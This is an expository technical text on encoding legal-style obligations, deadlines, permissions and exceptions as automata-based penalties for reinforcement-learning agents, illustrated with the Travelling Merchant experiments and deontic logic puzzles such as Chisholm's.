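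Because its input includes the action, the automaton can treat two choices in the same state differently. For a merchant at a tree, the input is $\{\mathit{at\_tree}, \mathit{extract}\}$ if it cuts the tree and $\{\mathit{at\_tree}, \mathit{north}\}$ if it moves north. Only the first input satisfies $\mathit{at\_tree} \land \mathit{extract}$, so only cutting incurs the penalty.

Pairing labels with actions also delays the detection of violations when a norm concerns only states. The automaton receives a state's label together with the action the agent takes there, so a merchant that walks into a dangerous area incurs the penalty for $F(\mathit{at\_danger})$ one step after entering, when it takes its next action. The delay usually makes little difference. But if an episode ends as soon as the agent reaches a forbidden state, there is no next action, so the automaton never receives that state's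 label and the violation goes undetected. A designer can prevent this by adding a dummy action at the end of each episode, or by attaching the prohibition to the action that leads into the forbidden state.

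## Deadlines, repeated violations and how to count them

The obligations discussed so far relate a condition to an act at a single step. For example, when the light is red, the driver either stops or does not. Many rules instead give people time to comply, such as thirty days to pay an invoice. An automaton for such a rule must track whether a duty is pending, and the designer must decide which state it enters after a violation. That decision determines how many violations count against the agent.

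### Three types of obligation

*Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (2020) describes an obligation of this kind by its trigger, requirement and deadline, written here as $b$, $a$ and $\tau$. *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes two types. An achievement obligation requires $a$ to become true at least once before the deadline, as when customers must pay within 30 days of receiving an invoice. A maintenance obligation requires $a$ at every step until the deadline, as when customers must keep a positive balance for 30 days after opening an account.

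Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, adds punctual obligations, which are in force for a single step. His examples come from an Australian telecommunications code. A supplier must acknowledge a telephone complaint immediately (a punctual obligation) but has two working days to acknowledge an emailed one (an achievement obligation).

Neufeld and colleagues gave each type a violation specification:

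| Type | The agent violates it when | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual, $O(a\mid b)$ | $b$ is true and $a$ is false at the same step | $\Diamond(b \land \neg a)$ |
| Maintenance, $O^M_\tau(a\mid b)$ | $a$ is false at some step from the trigger up to and including the deadline | $\Diamond(b \land (\neg \tau\, U\, \neg a))$ |
| Achievement, $O^A_\tau(a\mid b)$ | the deadline arrives and $a$ has not been true at any step from the trigger until then | $\Diamond(b \land (\neg a\, U\, \tau))$ |

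Under the achievement formula, an agent that fulfils the requirement on the deadline step itself is too late. The rules of Governatori and colleagues have the same effect, and their violation check for the 30-day invoice falls on day 31.

None of these formulas uses "always" or "sometimes" to mean "obligatory", so they avoid the problem with permission that Governatori saw in temporal logic. Governatori and Hashmi (2015), in *No Time for Compliance*, similarly questioned using linear temporal logic to check business processes.

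Deadlines are common in real regulation. When Governatori translated the complaint-handling section of the telecommunications code into rules, he counted 90 achievement obligations, 11 maintenance obligations and only 5 punctual ones. By contrast, most of the norms in the Travelling Merchant experiments are punctual.

### An automaton for a deadline

One Merchant norm does have a deadline. Starting from home, the merchant must reach the market before sunset:

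$$O^A_{\mathit{sundown}}(\mathit{at\_market}\mid\mathit{at\_home}), \quad\text{violated when}\quad \Diamond\big(\mathit{at\_home} \land (\neg\mathit{at\_market}\; U\; \mathit{sundown})\big).$$

The automaton for this formula has three states.

- **$q_0$, nothing pending.** The automaton stays here until a label contains `at_home`. If the sun is still up, it moves to $q_1$. If the sun is already down, it moves straight to $q_2$.
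- **$q_1$, duty pending.** If the label contains `sundown`, the automaton moves to $q_2$, even if the merchant is at the market on that step. If the merchant is at the market and the sun is up, it returns to $q_0$. Otherwise it stays in $q_1$.
- **$q_2$, violation.** This is the accepting state, and no input leads out of it.

Once the automaton has a way back to $q_0$, the direct move from $q_0$ to $q_2$ causes a merchant that comes home after dark to incur a violation on every step it spends there, even though the sunset deadline passed before it arrived. A designer who does not want this can change the trigger to $\mathit{at\_home} \land \neg\mathit{sundown}$.

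### Resets

As in the danger-zone example, an automaton for any of these formulas stays in its accepting state after the first violation unless the program resets it. Depending on how the program assigns penalties, it then either ignores later violations or penalises the agent at every later step, so the agent no longer has any reason to comply. Neufeld and colleagues note that a merchant forced through one dangerous area would not bother to avoid the next, since the punishment would be the same either way.

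How the automaton resets after a violation depends on the type of obligation. For punctual and achievement obligations, it returns to its initial state. For maintenance obligations, it returns to its state just before the violation, so the obligation stays in force. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues built these resets into the transition function of the product MDP. The reset depends only on the automaton's current state and input, so the Markov assumption still holds.

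The two resets are identical for punctual obligations, because the automaton has only one state besides the accepting one, but the choice between them matters for the other types. Suppose a customer must keep a positive balance from opening an account until the end of a trial period. In the table, the customer is overdrawn at steps 3, 4 and 6, and again at step 8, when the trial period is over. Each column shows the violations that one rule counts.

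| Step | Label | No reset, charge on entry | No reset, charge every step | Reset to initial state | Reset to previous state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `open`, `positive` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | `positive` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | `positive` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | `positive`, `end` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
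| Total | | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

Only the reset to the previous state penalizes exactly the three steps on which the customer broke the rule. After a reset to the initial state, the automaton would stay in that state until the customer opened another account.

Resetting to the previous state would be wrong for an achievement obligation. If a merchant missed the sunset deadline, the automaton would return to $q_1$, where every label containing `sundown` is a violation. The merchant would then incur a penalty at every remaining step of the night, even after reaching the market.

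Resetting to the previous state also gives wrong results at both the start and the end of a maintenance obligation. Suppose the customer opens the account with an overdraft and never pays anything in. At the first step, the automaton detects a violation and returns to its previous state, $q_0$, where no obligation is in force. It therefore counts one violation, whereas the rules of Governatori and colleagues give 31, one for each day from day 0 to day 30.

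The opposite error occurs at the deadline. In one of the paper's examples, a customer is overdrawn from day 20 to day 30. On day 30, the label shows both a breach and the end of the period. The automaton returns to $q_1$ and does not register the deadline, so it will charge the customer for any overdraft in the following months.

Both errors disappear with a different reset, in which the automaton responds to a violation by moving to the state it would have reached if $a$ had been true at that step. The obligation then comes into force when an account opens overdrawn, and it still ends on the last day if it is breached that day. The 2024 and 2025 Merchant experiments include no maintenance obligations, so they could not have revealed the problem.

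### One violation or ten

With the reset for maintenance obligations, a breach that lasts ten steps counts as ten violations. This agrees with the rules of Governatori and colleagues, under which a maintenance obligation is violated at every instant of the breach, but an achievement obligation only once, at the deadline. Violations of punctual norms also accumulate step by step. Under $F(\mathit{at\_danger})$, a merchant that spends three steps in a dangerous area incurs the penalty three times.

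Counting each step of a breach as a violation gives the agent a reason to end the breach quickly. But it also makes the total penalty depend on the step length, which is a technical choice. A car that follows too closely for ten seconds commits 10 violations if the simulator runs at one step per second and 100 at ten steps per second. A designer who changes the step length has to rescale the penalty per violation.

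The alternative is to count each continuous breach once. This needs an extra state for "in force and currently in breach", and the program penalizes the agent only when it enters that state. The customer in the table would then have two violations, one for steps 3 and 4 and one for step 6. But the rest of each breach then carries no penalty, so an agent that has already begun one has no reason to stop. Laws use both conventions, with some fines due per offence and others per day. The temporal formula does not specify which convention applies.

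### Two books, one deadline

Suppose a library member must return a borrowed book before the due date. The member borrows one book at step 1 and another at step 3, returns one at step 5, and still has the other at the due date, step 10. The automaton moves to $q_1$ at step 1 and stays there at step 3. At step 5, the label contains `return`, so the automaton goes back to $q_0$, and the member keeps the second book without penalty. A member who returns neither book is penalized for one violation, not two.

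The formula has the same defect, because a single fact, `return`, ends every pending duty at once. Governatori's formal definitions also merge the two duties unless they have different names, because they represent the obligations in force at each step as a set, which cannot contain the same item twice.

Giving each book its own labels and automaton solves the problem but enlarges the product MDP. Each automaton is either idle or pending, so 20 books produce $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, combinations of automaton states. If the books are interchangeable and share a due date, a single automaton that counts outstanding loans from 0 to 20 needs only 21 states. However, its cost must then depend on how many books are missing, instead of being 0 or 1.

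### Obligations that outlast their deadline

Governatori and colleagues distinguish obligations that persist after their deadline from those that do not. In their examples, a customer who misses the deadline for an invoice still has to pay, but a baker who misses a wedding no longer has to deliver the cake. Governatori later called the persistent kind perdurant. For example, a supplier that fails to acknowledge a complaint in time has violated the code but still has to acknowledge it.

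The reset to the initial state treats every achievement obligation like the wedding cake, so the agent incurs one penalty at the deadline and then has no further obligation. Such obligations appear to be the exception in real documents, though the evidence here comes from only two. Of the 90 achievement obligations in the telecommunications code, Governatori classified only 5 as non-perdurant. *On the Representation of Deadlines in a Rental Agreement* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) examined a contract for a marina berth and found no achievement obligation that lapsed at its deadline.

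The difference affects what a learning agent does after the deadline. If the automaton has returned to $q_0$, the agent incurs the same penalty for paying an invoice one day late as for never paying it, so it saves money by never paying. *Towards a Formal Framework for Partial Compliance of Business Processes* (2020) treats late payment as partial compliance because the company that sent the invoice eventually receives its revenue.

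One more state, $q_{\text{late}}$, is enough to represent this. The automaton enters it when the deadline passes and returns to $q_0$ when the agent does $a$. The designer can impose a fixed penalty on entry, a smaller penalty for each step spent there, or both. With only the entry penalty, the agent would again have no reason to act late rather than never.

A similar mismatch arises when the agent acts early. Governatori calls an achievement obligation preemptive if the agent may fulfil it before it comes into force, and classified 41 of the 90 as preemptive. The violation specification counts only what happens from the trigger onwards, so a customer who pays before the invoice arrives is still penalised at the deadline, even if paying in advance is allowed. Fixing this also requires another state, to record that the obligation has already been fulfilled.

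### Duties still pending at the end of an episode

The formula $\neg a\, U\, \tau$ is true only if the deadline arrives, so an agent incurs no violation if the episode ends while the automaton is in $q_1$. Training can therefore teach an agent that can end episodes to do so just before a deadline it is going to miss. If every episode ends before the deadline, the norm has no effect. Maintenance obligations do not have this problem, because an agent that has kept the condition up to the last step has done everything required of it so far.

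Regorous, the compliance checker that Governatori describes, sorts obligations into fulfilled, violated and pending. It accepts a process only if the process fulfils every obligation or compensates for its violation, so a duty still pending at the end counts against the process. A designer can get the same effect by using the label `Done` from the original restraining bolt as a second deadline, replacing $\tau$ by $\tau \lor \mathit{Done}$. `Done` has to arrive one step after the last ordinary step, or an agent that fulfils its duty on that last step would count as late.

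Whether to penalize an agent for a pending duty depends on why the episode ended. If the agent finished its task or gave up, it will not fulfil the duty later, so a penalty is reasonable. If the simulator reached its step limit, the agent might still have complied in time.

### What a finite automaton can count

Most of these repairs add a state or two. The automaton does not need to count the total number of violations, because the learning algorithm adds up the costs. It needs more memory only if the verdict or cost at a given step depends on how many events occurred earlier or how long ago they occurred.

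| What the automaton has to keep track of | States needed, not counting the violation state |
|---|---|
| Whether a punctual obligation is broken now | 1 |
| Whether a duty with a deadline is in force | 2 |
| Separate spells of breach of a maintenance obligation | 3 |
| Whether a duty is pending or already late | 3 |
| Up to $K$ interchangeable loans with one due date | $K + 1$ |
| A 30-day limit, if one payment settles all invoices | about 30 |
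| A 30-day limit, if each invoice needs its own payment | up to $2^{30}$, over a billion |
| Any number of loans, with no upper limit | no finite number is enough |

The figure of $2^{30}$ assumes at most one invoice a day. The automaton has to distinguish every set of days in the last 30 on which a still unpaid invoice arrived. The last row holds because an automaton with $n$ states must end up in the same state for at least two of the $n + 1$ loan counts from 0 to $n$. It then treats the two cases alike, although the borrower has to return more books in one than in the other.

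When fines rise with repeated offences, the memory needed also depends on whether they stop rising. If the fine is doubled once, from the third offence onwards, the automaton only has to distinguish between zero, one, and two or more earlier offences. If the fine keeps rising without limit, the program needs a counter. A step limit on episodes makes the memory finite, since an agent that borrows one book at a time can make at most 1,000 loans in 1,000 steps. But the learning algorithm may then have to explore a thousand copies of the environment.

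### Discounting and delayed violations

Even with a suitable automaton, the agent does not minimise the plain number of violations. Neufeld and colleagues proved in 2025 that a policy which is optimal for every norm at once minimises the discounted count of violations of each norm. A violation $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$ in this count. With $\gamma = 0.9$,

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12,$$

so a violation 20 steps away weighs about 12% as much as one now. Eight violations at step 20 together weigh 0.97, slightly less than a single violation at step 0. A policy that breaks the norm eight times later therefore scores better than one that breaks it once immediately.

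Discounting also makes the penalty for a long breach small relative to its length. Ten consecutive violations starting now have a total weight of 6.5, and a breach that never ends has a total of only $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$.

Under discounting, an agent benefits from delaying a task only when the penalty exceeds the discounted reward. Suppose a merchant must pass through a dangerous area, with an immediate penalty of 50, to make a sale worth 100 ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, setting out at once has a value of $-50 + 100 \times 0.9^{10} \approx -15.1$. Waiting 20 steps first, if there is no penalty for waiting, raises the value to about $-1.8$, and never setting out is better still. If the penalty is 20 instead, setting out at once is worth about 14.9 and waiting reduces this to 1.8, so the merchant leaves at once.

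Discounting especially weakens the penalties for violating achievement obligations, because they fall at the deadline, possibly long after the choice that made the violation inevitable. If the sun sets 20 steps after the merchant chooses its route, a penalty of 50 weighs only about 6 at the moment of choice. For the penalty to weigh 50 then, the designer would have to set it to about 411. Delay also makes a penalty harder to learn from, a problem that arose in later experiments with the game Pac-Man.

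### The merchant before sunset

In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues tested the sunset norm, which they called "early". They attached a penalty of 50 to the norm's violation specification and trained the merchant for 5,000 episodes. The merchant learned to take a shorter, less profitable route than it takes without norms, and reached the market by sunset.

The penalty was therefore large enough in this environment, despite the discount. When Neufeld and colleagues used the norm again in 2025, their algorithm computed a weight of 15.5 for it. That calculation also included a lower-ranked ban on dangerous areas, so it does not show that 15.5 would have been enough in the "early" case.

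The result shows that an agent can learn to meet a deadline through an automaton that tracks a pending duty. However, it is a single trajectory on one map, and violations are easy to count there. The merchant leaves home once and faces one sunset, so a normal journey contains at most one violation and the automaton's reset hardly matters. The norm also doesn't specify whether a merchant that misses the sunset should still go to the market, and the merchant has reason to go anyway because it earns its money there.

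## Permissions and exceptions

An automaton for an obligation or a prohibition detects breaches, but an agent cannot breach a permission. For example, a driver who is allowed to turn right does nothing wrong by going straight on. Permissions still affect what an agent should do, because they usually lift a prohibition in particular cases. A designer who works with costs therefore has to include permissions in the costs of other norms.

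### Weak and strong permission

Early deontic logicians took "permitted" to mean "not forbidden". The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright once held this view but abandoned it in 1963. He pointed out that no authority can list every possible act in advance, since new skills and institutions create new ones. A lawmaker who has never heard of an act has neither forbidden it nor decided to allow it. Von Wright therefore called an act weakly permitted if it is not forbidden, and strongly permitted if, in addition, the authority has made it subject to a norm.

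*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) defines weak and strong permission for a system of rules that can defeat one another. An act is weakly permitted if the rules do not yield an obligation to refrain from it. It is strongly permitted if a permissive rule applies to it and every applicable rule against it is defeated by a stronger one. Every strongly permitted act is therefore also weakly permitted, but not the other way round.

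The two accounts classify obligatory acts differently. An obligatory act is strongly permitted under von Wright's definition because it is not forbidden and a norm covers it. Governatori and colleagues treat it as only weakly permitted unless a separate rule allows it. The table applies both definitions to a merchant who must reach the market before sunset and may cut a tree only while carrying no wood.

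| Act | Weakly permitted | Strongly permitted (von Wright) | Strongly permitted (Governatori and colleagues) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting ore, which no norm mentions | yes | no | no | 0 |
| Reaching the market before sunset | yes | yes | no | 0 |
| Cutting a tree while carrying no wood | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| Cutting a tree while carrying wood | no | no | no | penalty |

An obligation cannot replace a permissive rule. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a ban on U-turns at traffic lights that does not apply where a sign allows them. If a designer writes the sign as an obligation to make a U-turn, and this obligation overrides the ban, every driver who goes straight on at the sign is in breach.

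"Not forbidden" is ambiguous when norms conflict. Suppose one rule bans vehicles from a park, another requires emergency vehicles to enter, and neither is stronger. In the logic of Governatori and colleagues, neither obligation follows, so an ambulance is weakly permitted both to enter and to stay out. *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable* (2024) also describes a second option, which is to draw no conclusion from an unresolved conflict. Separate penalties produce neither result. For example, an ambulance penalized 30 for entering and 50 for staying out will enter and incur the 30.

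Some legal philosophers doubt that there are two kinds of permission. Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin hold that there is only one prescriptive kind, and that weak and strong permission differ only in how a permission comes about within a system of norms. They rely on the distinction between norms, which prescribe something, and norm-propositions, which report what some authority has prescribed (explained in Åqvist 2008). Alf Ross objected to the idea of a permissive norm. In *Sin permiso*, Monti (2013) finds Alchourrón and Bulygin's replies to Ross unsatisfactory and would give up permissive norms, along with the distinction between weak and strong permission, unless there are further reasons to keep them.

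### Why a permission has no cost of its own

Nobody can violate a permission, so its violation specification would be a formula that is never true, and the automaton would output 0 at every step. A penalty of any size would therefore have no effect.

Rewarding the permitted act would be worse, because it would encourage the agent to do something it is merely allowed to do. If every U-turn at the sign earned 10 points, a learning driver might keep making U-turns there to collect more points.

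Governatori and colleagues describe a right as a permission for one party that creates an obligation for another. Under American copyright law, for instance, the owner may claim damages, and the infringer then has to pay them. If the infringer violates this obligation, the cost falls on the infringer, not the owner.

### Two ways to encode an exception

Suppose that the prohibition $F(a|b_1)$ has an exception: the agent may do $a$ if $b_2$ also holds. A designer can narrow the prohibition so that it no longer covers the exception. The normative restraining bolt then contains a single pair,

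$$\big(\Diamond(a \land b_1 \land \neg b_2),\; -p\big).$$

Alternatively, the designer can leave the prohibition as it is and add a refund. Neufeld and colleagues chose this method in 2024. The bolt then contains a violation specification and an exception specification, with equal and opposite amounts:

$$\big(\Diamond(a \land b_1),\; -p\big), \qquad \big(\Diamond(a \land b_1 \land b_2),\; +p\big).$$

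Their test case is an "environmentally friendly" merchant. It must not extract wood from trees, but it may do so if it has no wood in its inventory. The penalty and the refund are both 100 points:

$$\big(\Diamond(\mathit{at\_tree} \land \mathit{extract}),\; -100\big), \qquad \big(\Diamond(\mathit{at\_tree} \land \mathit{extract} \land \neg\mathit{has\_wood}),\; +100\big).$$

The narrowed version of the same norm would be $(\Diamond(\mathit{at\_tree} \land \mathit{extract} \land \mathit{has\_wood}),\, -100)$. The table lists what each encoding adds to the merchant's reward in one step.

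| What the merchant does | Prohibition | Refund | Total with refund | Narrowed prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a tree alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extracts ore from a rock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cuts a tree, carrying no wood | −100 | +100 | 0 | 0 |
| Cuts a tree, carrying wood | −100 | 0 | −100 | −100 |

After 5,000 training episodes with the refund, the merchant extracted wood exactly once and otherwise took the most profitable route. The refund does not change how large the penalty has to be, because the merchant loses the full 100 points for a second tree with or without it. In the miniature game, cutting the tree was worth 103.14 points at the moment of cutting, so a penalty of 100 would have been slightly too small.

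Neufeld and colleagues had used the narrowed prohibition in 2022, when collecting wood still took two actions, extracting it from a tree and picking it up. At first they banned only picking up wood, with the same exception for a merchant that had none. On the best compliant path, the merchant kept extracting wood it was not allowed to pick up, because extraction alone earned a small reward. When they extended the ban and the exception to extraction, the merchant on the best compliant path extracted wood from only one tree. They selected these paths by hand instead of training an agent to find them, so the two papers do not compare how well an agent learns under each encoding.

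In both papers, the exception limits how much wood the merchant carries, not how many trees it cuts down, so a merchant that surrenders its wood to bandits may cut down another tree. To limit the merchant to one tree per journey, the automaton would have to record whether the merchant had already cut one down.

### When the encodings agree

The two encodings are equivalent when the penalty and the refund fall on the same step. Write $[\varphi]$ for 1 if $\varphi$ is true at a step and 0 otherwise. Then

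$$p\,[a \land b_1] \;-\; p\,[a \land b_1 \land b_2] \;=\; p\,[a \land b_1 \land \neg b_2].$$

The left-hand side is the net cost with a refund, and the right-hand side is the cost under the narrowed prohibition. They are equal at every step, so they remain equal after discounting, and the agent ranks policies the same way under both. For punctual norms, the second automaton does not enlarge the product MDP, because with resets it has only one state besides the accepting one.

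Equality is harder to achieve for norms with deadlines. Suppose a merchant who falls ill is excused from reaching the market by sunset, and the penalty for being late is 50. If the exception specification becomes true when the merchant falls ill, 20 steps before sunset, the merchant receives 50 points immediately. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later penalty is worth only about 6 points at that moment, so illness brings a net gain of 44. If the merchant reaches the market in time anyway, it keeps all 50. To avoid this, the designer has to write an exception specification that becomes true only at sunset, and only if the merchant has missed the deadline.

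After a violation, the automaton for a maintenance obligation returns to its previous state, but in 2024 Neufeld and colleagues returned the automaton for a permission to its initial state. This difference can leave penalties for permitted conduct. Suppose a customer must keep a positive balance but may be overdrawn during a payment holiday. If the customer is overdrawn for three days of the holiday, the obligation automaton registers three violations. The permission automaton cancels one penalty and cannot cancel another until the customer opens another account, so two penalties remain. Giving both automata the same reset solves this problem.

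Even when the totals agree, a refund distorts the violation count. The automaton for the wood ban still records a violation when the merchant cuts the permitted tree, so someone who reads the count without the refund would conclude that the merchant had broken the norm. A refund can also fail to make the exception work when objectives are strictly ranked. If the unmodified ban comes first, only policies that never cut a tree are best on it, and a refund in a separate, lower objective cannot change that.

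### A permission that starts later

In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues tested the refund with a change in the norms. The ban on cutting trees applied from the start, but the permission to cut while carrying no wood came into force only after 15 steps. They gave each norm its own learned estimate of future violations and combined the estimates each time the agent chose an action. In simplified notation, the score of action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ is

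$$Q_R(s,a) \;-\; \sum_i w_i\, f_i(t)\, N_i(s,a).$$

$Q_R$ is the expected return from the task, and $N_i$ is the expected discounted number of times that automaton $i$ reaches its accepting state. The switch $f_i(t)$ is 1 when norm $i$ is in force and 0 otherwise.

Their algorithm computed a weight of 88.1 for the ban. Because it was designed for violations, it can only compute positive weights, so the researchers set the exception's weight to −88.1 themselves. The merchant passed the first tree without cutting it, cut the second once the permission was in force, and cut no more trees after that.

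The switch lets a designer add or remove a norm without relearning the estimates, although the weights may need recalculating. But the agent does not prepare for the change. Until step 15, the score leaves out all future refunds, so a merchant that reaches a tree at step 13 has no reason to wait two steps. This is appropriate if the change comes as a surprise, but if the authority has announced the date, a sensible merchant might wait.

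A designer can make the agent plan ahead by adding a label, `in_force`, and narrowing the prohibition to

$$\Diamond\big(\mathit{at\_tree} \land \mathit{extract} \land (\mathit{has\_wood} \lor \neg\mathit{in\_force})\big).$$

The agent's state then has to include a clock that runs up to step 15, which can multiply the number of states by 16, and the agent has to train with the new formula.

### When refunds pay too much

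The wood-cutting experiments have one ban and one exception. With more norms, the refund can exceed the penalty, so the agent earns a bonus for doing something that is merely allowed.

Suppose the merchant may cut a tree if it carries no wood, and may also cut one if it holds a felling licence. A designer adds a refund of 100 for each permission. A licensed merchant with no wood then receives $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$ points for cutting a tree, on top of what the wood is worth. In general, if $k$ permissions cover the same act, the agent's reward changes by

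$$(k-1)\,p.$$

With one permission the result is zero, as it should be. Each further permission adds another $p$.

Such overlaps are likely in real legislation. Governatori and colleagues discuss an Australian law that forbids anyone without a licence to engage in credit activities, with a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units. The same section lists exceptions under which no licence is needed. If a designer encoded each exception as a refund, a licensed lender who also met one of these exceptions would gain 2,000 units every time it made a loan. This cannot happen in the logic of Governatori and colleagues, because a second permissive rule for an act that is already permitted leaves it permitted.

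One repair is to merge the exceptions into a single specification, $\Diamond(a \land b_1 \land (b_2 \lor b_3))$, with a single refund. Another is to keep them separate and add a correction for every overlap. Two exceptions need one correction, but five need 26 and ten need 1,013. It is simpler for the program to impose the penalty only if no exception applies at that step. However, the result is no longer a weighted sum of separate costs, so the designer can no longer switch each norm on and off using its own learned estimate.

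A refund also gives the agent too much if its condition is broader than the ban's. If the designer left `at_tree` out of the exception specification, a merchant without wood would earn 100 points for extracting ore from a rock, which no norm forbids. A refund can give too little when two bans cover the same act. A merchant that cuts a protected tree on private land may incur a penalty for each ban, and a refund tied to one ban leaves the other penalty in place. This is correct if the permission was an exception to only that ban. If the authority meant to allow the act outright, the designer needs a refund for each ban.

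Suspending norms can also give the agent too much reward. In the 2025 method, the ban and its exception have separate switches. If the designer switches off the ban but leaves the exception on, a merchant without wood receives 88.1 points for every tree it cuts. The formula doesn't prevent this, so the designer has to make sure that the exception is active only while the ban is. The two weights also have to stay equal. If a later calculation lowered the ban's weight to 60 and left the exception's at 88.1, the merchant would gain 28.1 points for each tree it was permitted to cut.

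Under a cost budget, excess refunds can offset the cost of unrelated violations. Suppose the total cost must not exceed zero, and entering a dangerous area costs 100. The licensed merchant without wood cuts a tree at a net cost of −100 and then enters a dangerous area. Its total is zero, so it stays within the budget despite breaking a norm unrelated to trees. With a narrowed prohibition, the total would be 100 and the policy would exceed the budget. Because a budget limits the average cost across runs, excess refunds in some runs can also offset violations in others.

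These negative costs make Slater's condition easier to satisfy. With ordinary violation costs, no policy can stay strictly below a budget of zero, but a policy whose refunds exceed its violation costs can. The usual guarantee for Lagrangian relaxation may then apply, but only because a policy can now commit violations and still meet a budget of zero.

Separate budgets for each norm prevent the merchant from using tree-cutting credit to enter dangerous areas. But the designer has to count the refund towards the ban's budget. If the exception has its own budget, the permitted tree counts as a full violation of the ban. Setting the ban's budget to zero then rules out the act that the exception was meant to allow.

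### The price of narrowing the prohibition

A narrowed prohibition cannot reward the agent, because its cost is never negative. If two exceptions overlap, the formula $\Diamond(a \land b_1 \land \neg b_2 \land \neg b_3)$ is false whenever either one applies. If the designer suspends the prohibition, its exceptions are suspended too.

The disadvantage is that a permission no longer has its own formula. Whenever an authority grants a new exception, the designer has to find every prohibition it affects, rewrite each one and compile new automata. Neufeld and colleagues called this approach tedious but possible.

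Exceptions can also have exceptions. Suppose a licensed merchant may fell trees, except in the fire season, when only foresters may. The violation specification becomes

$$\Diamond\big(\mathit{at\_tree} \land \mathit{extract} \land (\neg\mathit{licence} \lor (\mathit{fire\_season} \land \neg\mathit{forester}))\big).$$

The formula treats an unlicensed forester as a violator in every season. This is right only if foresters need a licence, which the designer has to decide before writing the formula. Ranked rules would require the same decision, but each rule would still be recognisable afterwards.

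In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues automated the rewriting with an algorithm that tests every possible combination of labels against the rules. The algorithm needs to run only once, before training, but 20 labels give more than a million combinations.

Refunds let the designer add an exception without changing the original ban. But a refund has to match the ban in amount, condition, timing and periods of suspension, and must not overlap with other refunds, so a designer who changes the ban has to check every exception to it. For a small and stable set of norms, narrowing the ban is safer. Refunds are more useful when permissions come and go during operation, provided that a program checks for overlaps and suspends each exception together with its ban.

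### Expressly allowed or never regulated

Extracting ore and cutting the first tree both have a net cost of zero. There is no norm about extracting ore, but an explicit norm permits cutting the first tree. The agent's total reward does not distinguish the two cases.

If the designer narrows the prohibition, the formulas also no longer show whether an act is permitted by an exception or was never banned. The specification $\Diamond(\mathit{at\_tree} \land \mathit{extract} \land \mathit{has\_wood})$ fits both an authority that banned all felling and then made an exception, and one that only ever banned taking more wood than one load and never considered the first tree. With a refund, the designer can still see the exception in the bolt, but only if there is a ban for it to cancel. A permission granted before any ban exists cannot be added to the bolt as a refund, because the refund would be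 a bonus.

The loss is harmless as long as the norms stay fixed, because the agent only needs to know which acts carry a cost. This fits Alchourrón and Bulygin's view that the two permissions differ in their origin within the system, not in what they prescribe. Their origin matters when someone changes the system.

Suppose the authority later forbids all extraction in the forest, with a penalty of 60. The ban applies to the ore, which was only weakly permitted. But an earlier norm expressly permits the merchant to cut the first tree, and in the logic of Governatori and colleagues, the ban does not override an explicit permission unless the lawmaker makes it the stronger rule. Legal theorists value strong permissions partly for this protection against future prohibitions. The restraining bolt applies the penalty to both the ore and the tree under either encoding, so the ban overrides the earlier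 permission without anyone having decided that it should.

Removing a norm can cause similar trouble when another norm depends on a permission. Suppose one norm bans felling trees without a licence, and another lets people sell timber only if they are free to fell trees. The authority then repeals the ban without replacing it. If "free to" means weakly permitted, anyone may now sell timber. If it means strongly permitted, nobody may, because no norm expressly allows felling. When a rule's condition mentions a permission, Governatori and colleagues require that permission to be explicit, but they also show how to accept weak permissions instead. An automaton reads only the facts in its labels, so the designer has to choose between these readings before compiling the formula.

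A designer can keep the missing information by storing a list of explicit permissions outside the automata and checking every new norm against it. The absence of a prohibition is harder to record because it depends on the whole set of norms and on how people interpret them. In *A Logical Framework for Weak Permissions in Criminal Procedure*, Governatori and Rotolo study criminal trials in which no explicit prohibition covers the conduct and a judge must decide whether it was weakly permitted.

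## Obligations triggered by an earlier violation

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies when someone has violated a primary obligation and no exception covers them. For example, someone who was obliged to return a library book on time but returned it late ought to pay a fine, and someone who has hurt a friend ought to apologise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, these obligations matter because most people neglect their primary duties from time to time and should still make the best of a bad situation.

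Contrary-to-duty obligations are easy to express in English, but logicians have disagreed about how to formalise them since the 1960s. Designers run into a similar problem when they put all of an agent's norms into one temporal formula, and they can largely avoid it by giving each norm a separate penalty.

### Chisholm's four sentences

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the standard puzzle in 1963. In *Dyadic Standard Deontic Logic*, van der Torre, Parent and Sun give it as four sentences:

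- **A.** It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours.
- **B.** It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
- **C.** If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- **D.** Jones does not go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Standard deontic logic cannot preserve both features. It has a single operator $O$, "it ought to be that". In this logic, $O(x \rightarrow y)$ and $Ox$ together imply $Oy$, and $Ox$ is inconsistent with $O\neg x$.

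Let $g$ stand for "Jones goes" and $t$ for "Jones tells them". The most literal translation of the four sentences is $Og$, $O(g \rightarrow t)$, $\neg g \rightarrow O\neg t$ and $\neg g$. Sentences A and B imply $Ot$, while C and D imply $O\neg t$, so the set is contradictory. One can try to avoid the contradiction by moving the operator in B or C, but then one sentence becomes redundant.

| Translation of B | Translation of C | Result |
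|---|---|---|
| $O(g \rightarrow t)$ | $\neg g \rightarrow O\neg t$ | Contradiction |
| $g \rightarrow Ot$ | $\neg g \rightarrow O\neg t$ | B follows from D, because its condition is false |
| $O(g \rightarrow t)$ | $O(\neg g \rightarrow \neg t)$ | C follows from A |
| $g \rightarrow Ot$ | $O(\neg g \rightarrow \neg t)$ | B follows from D, and C follows from A |

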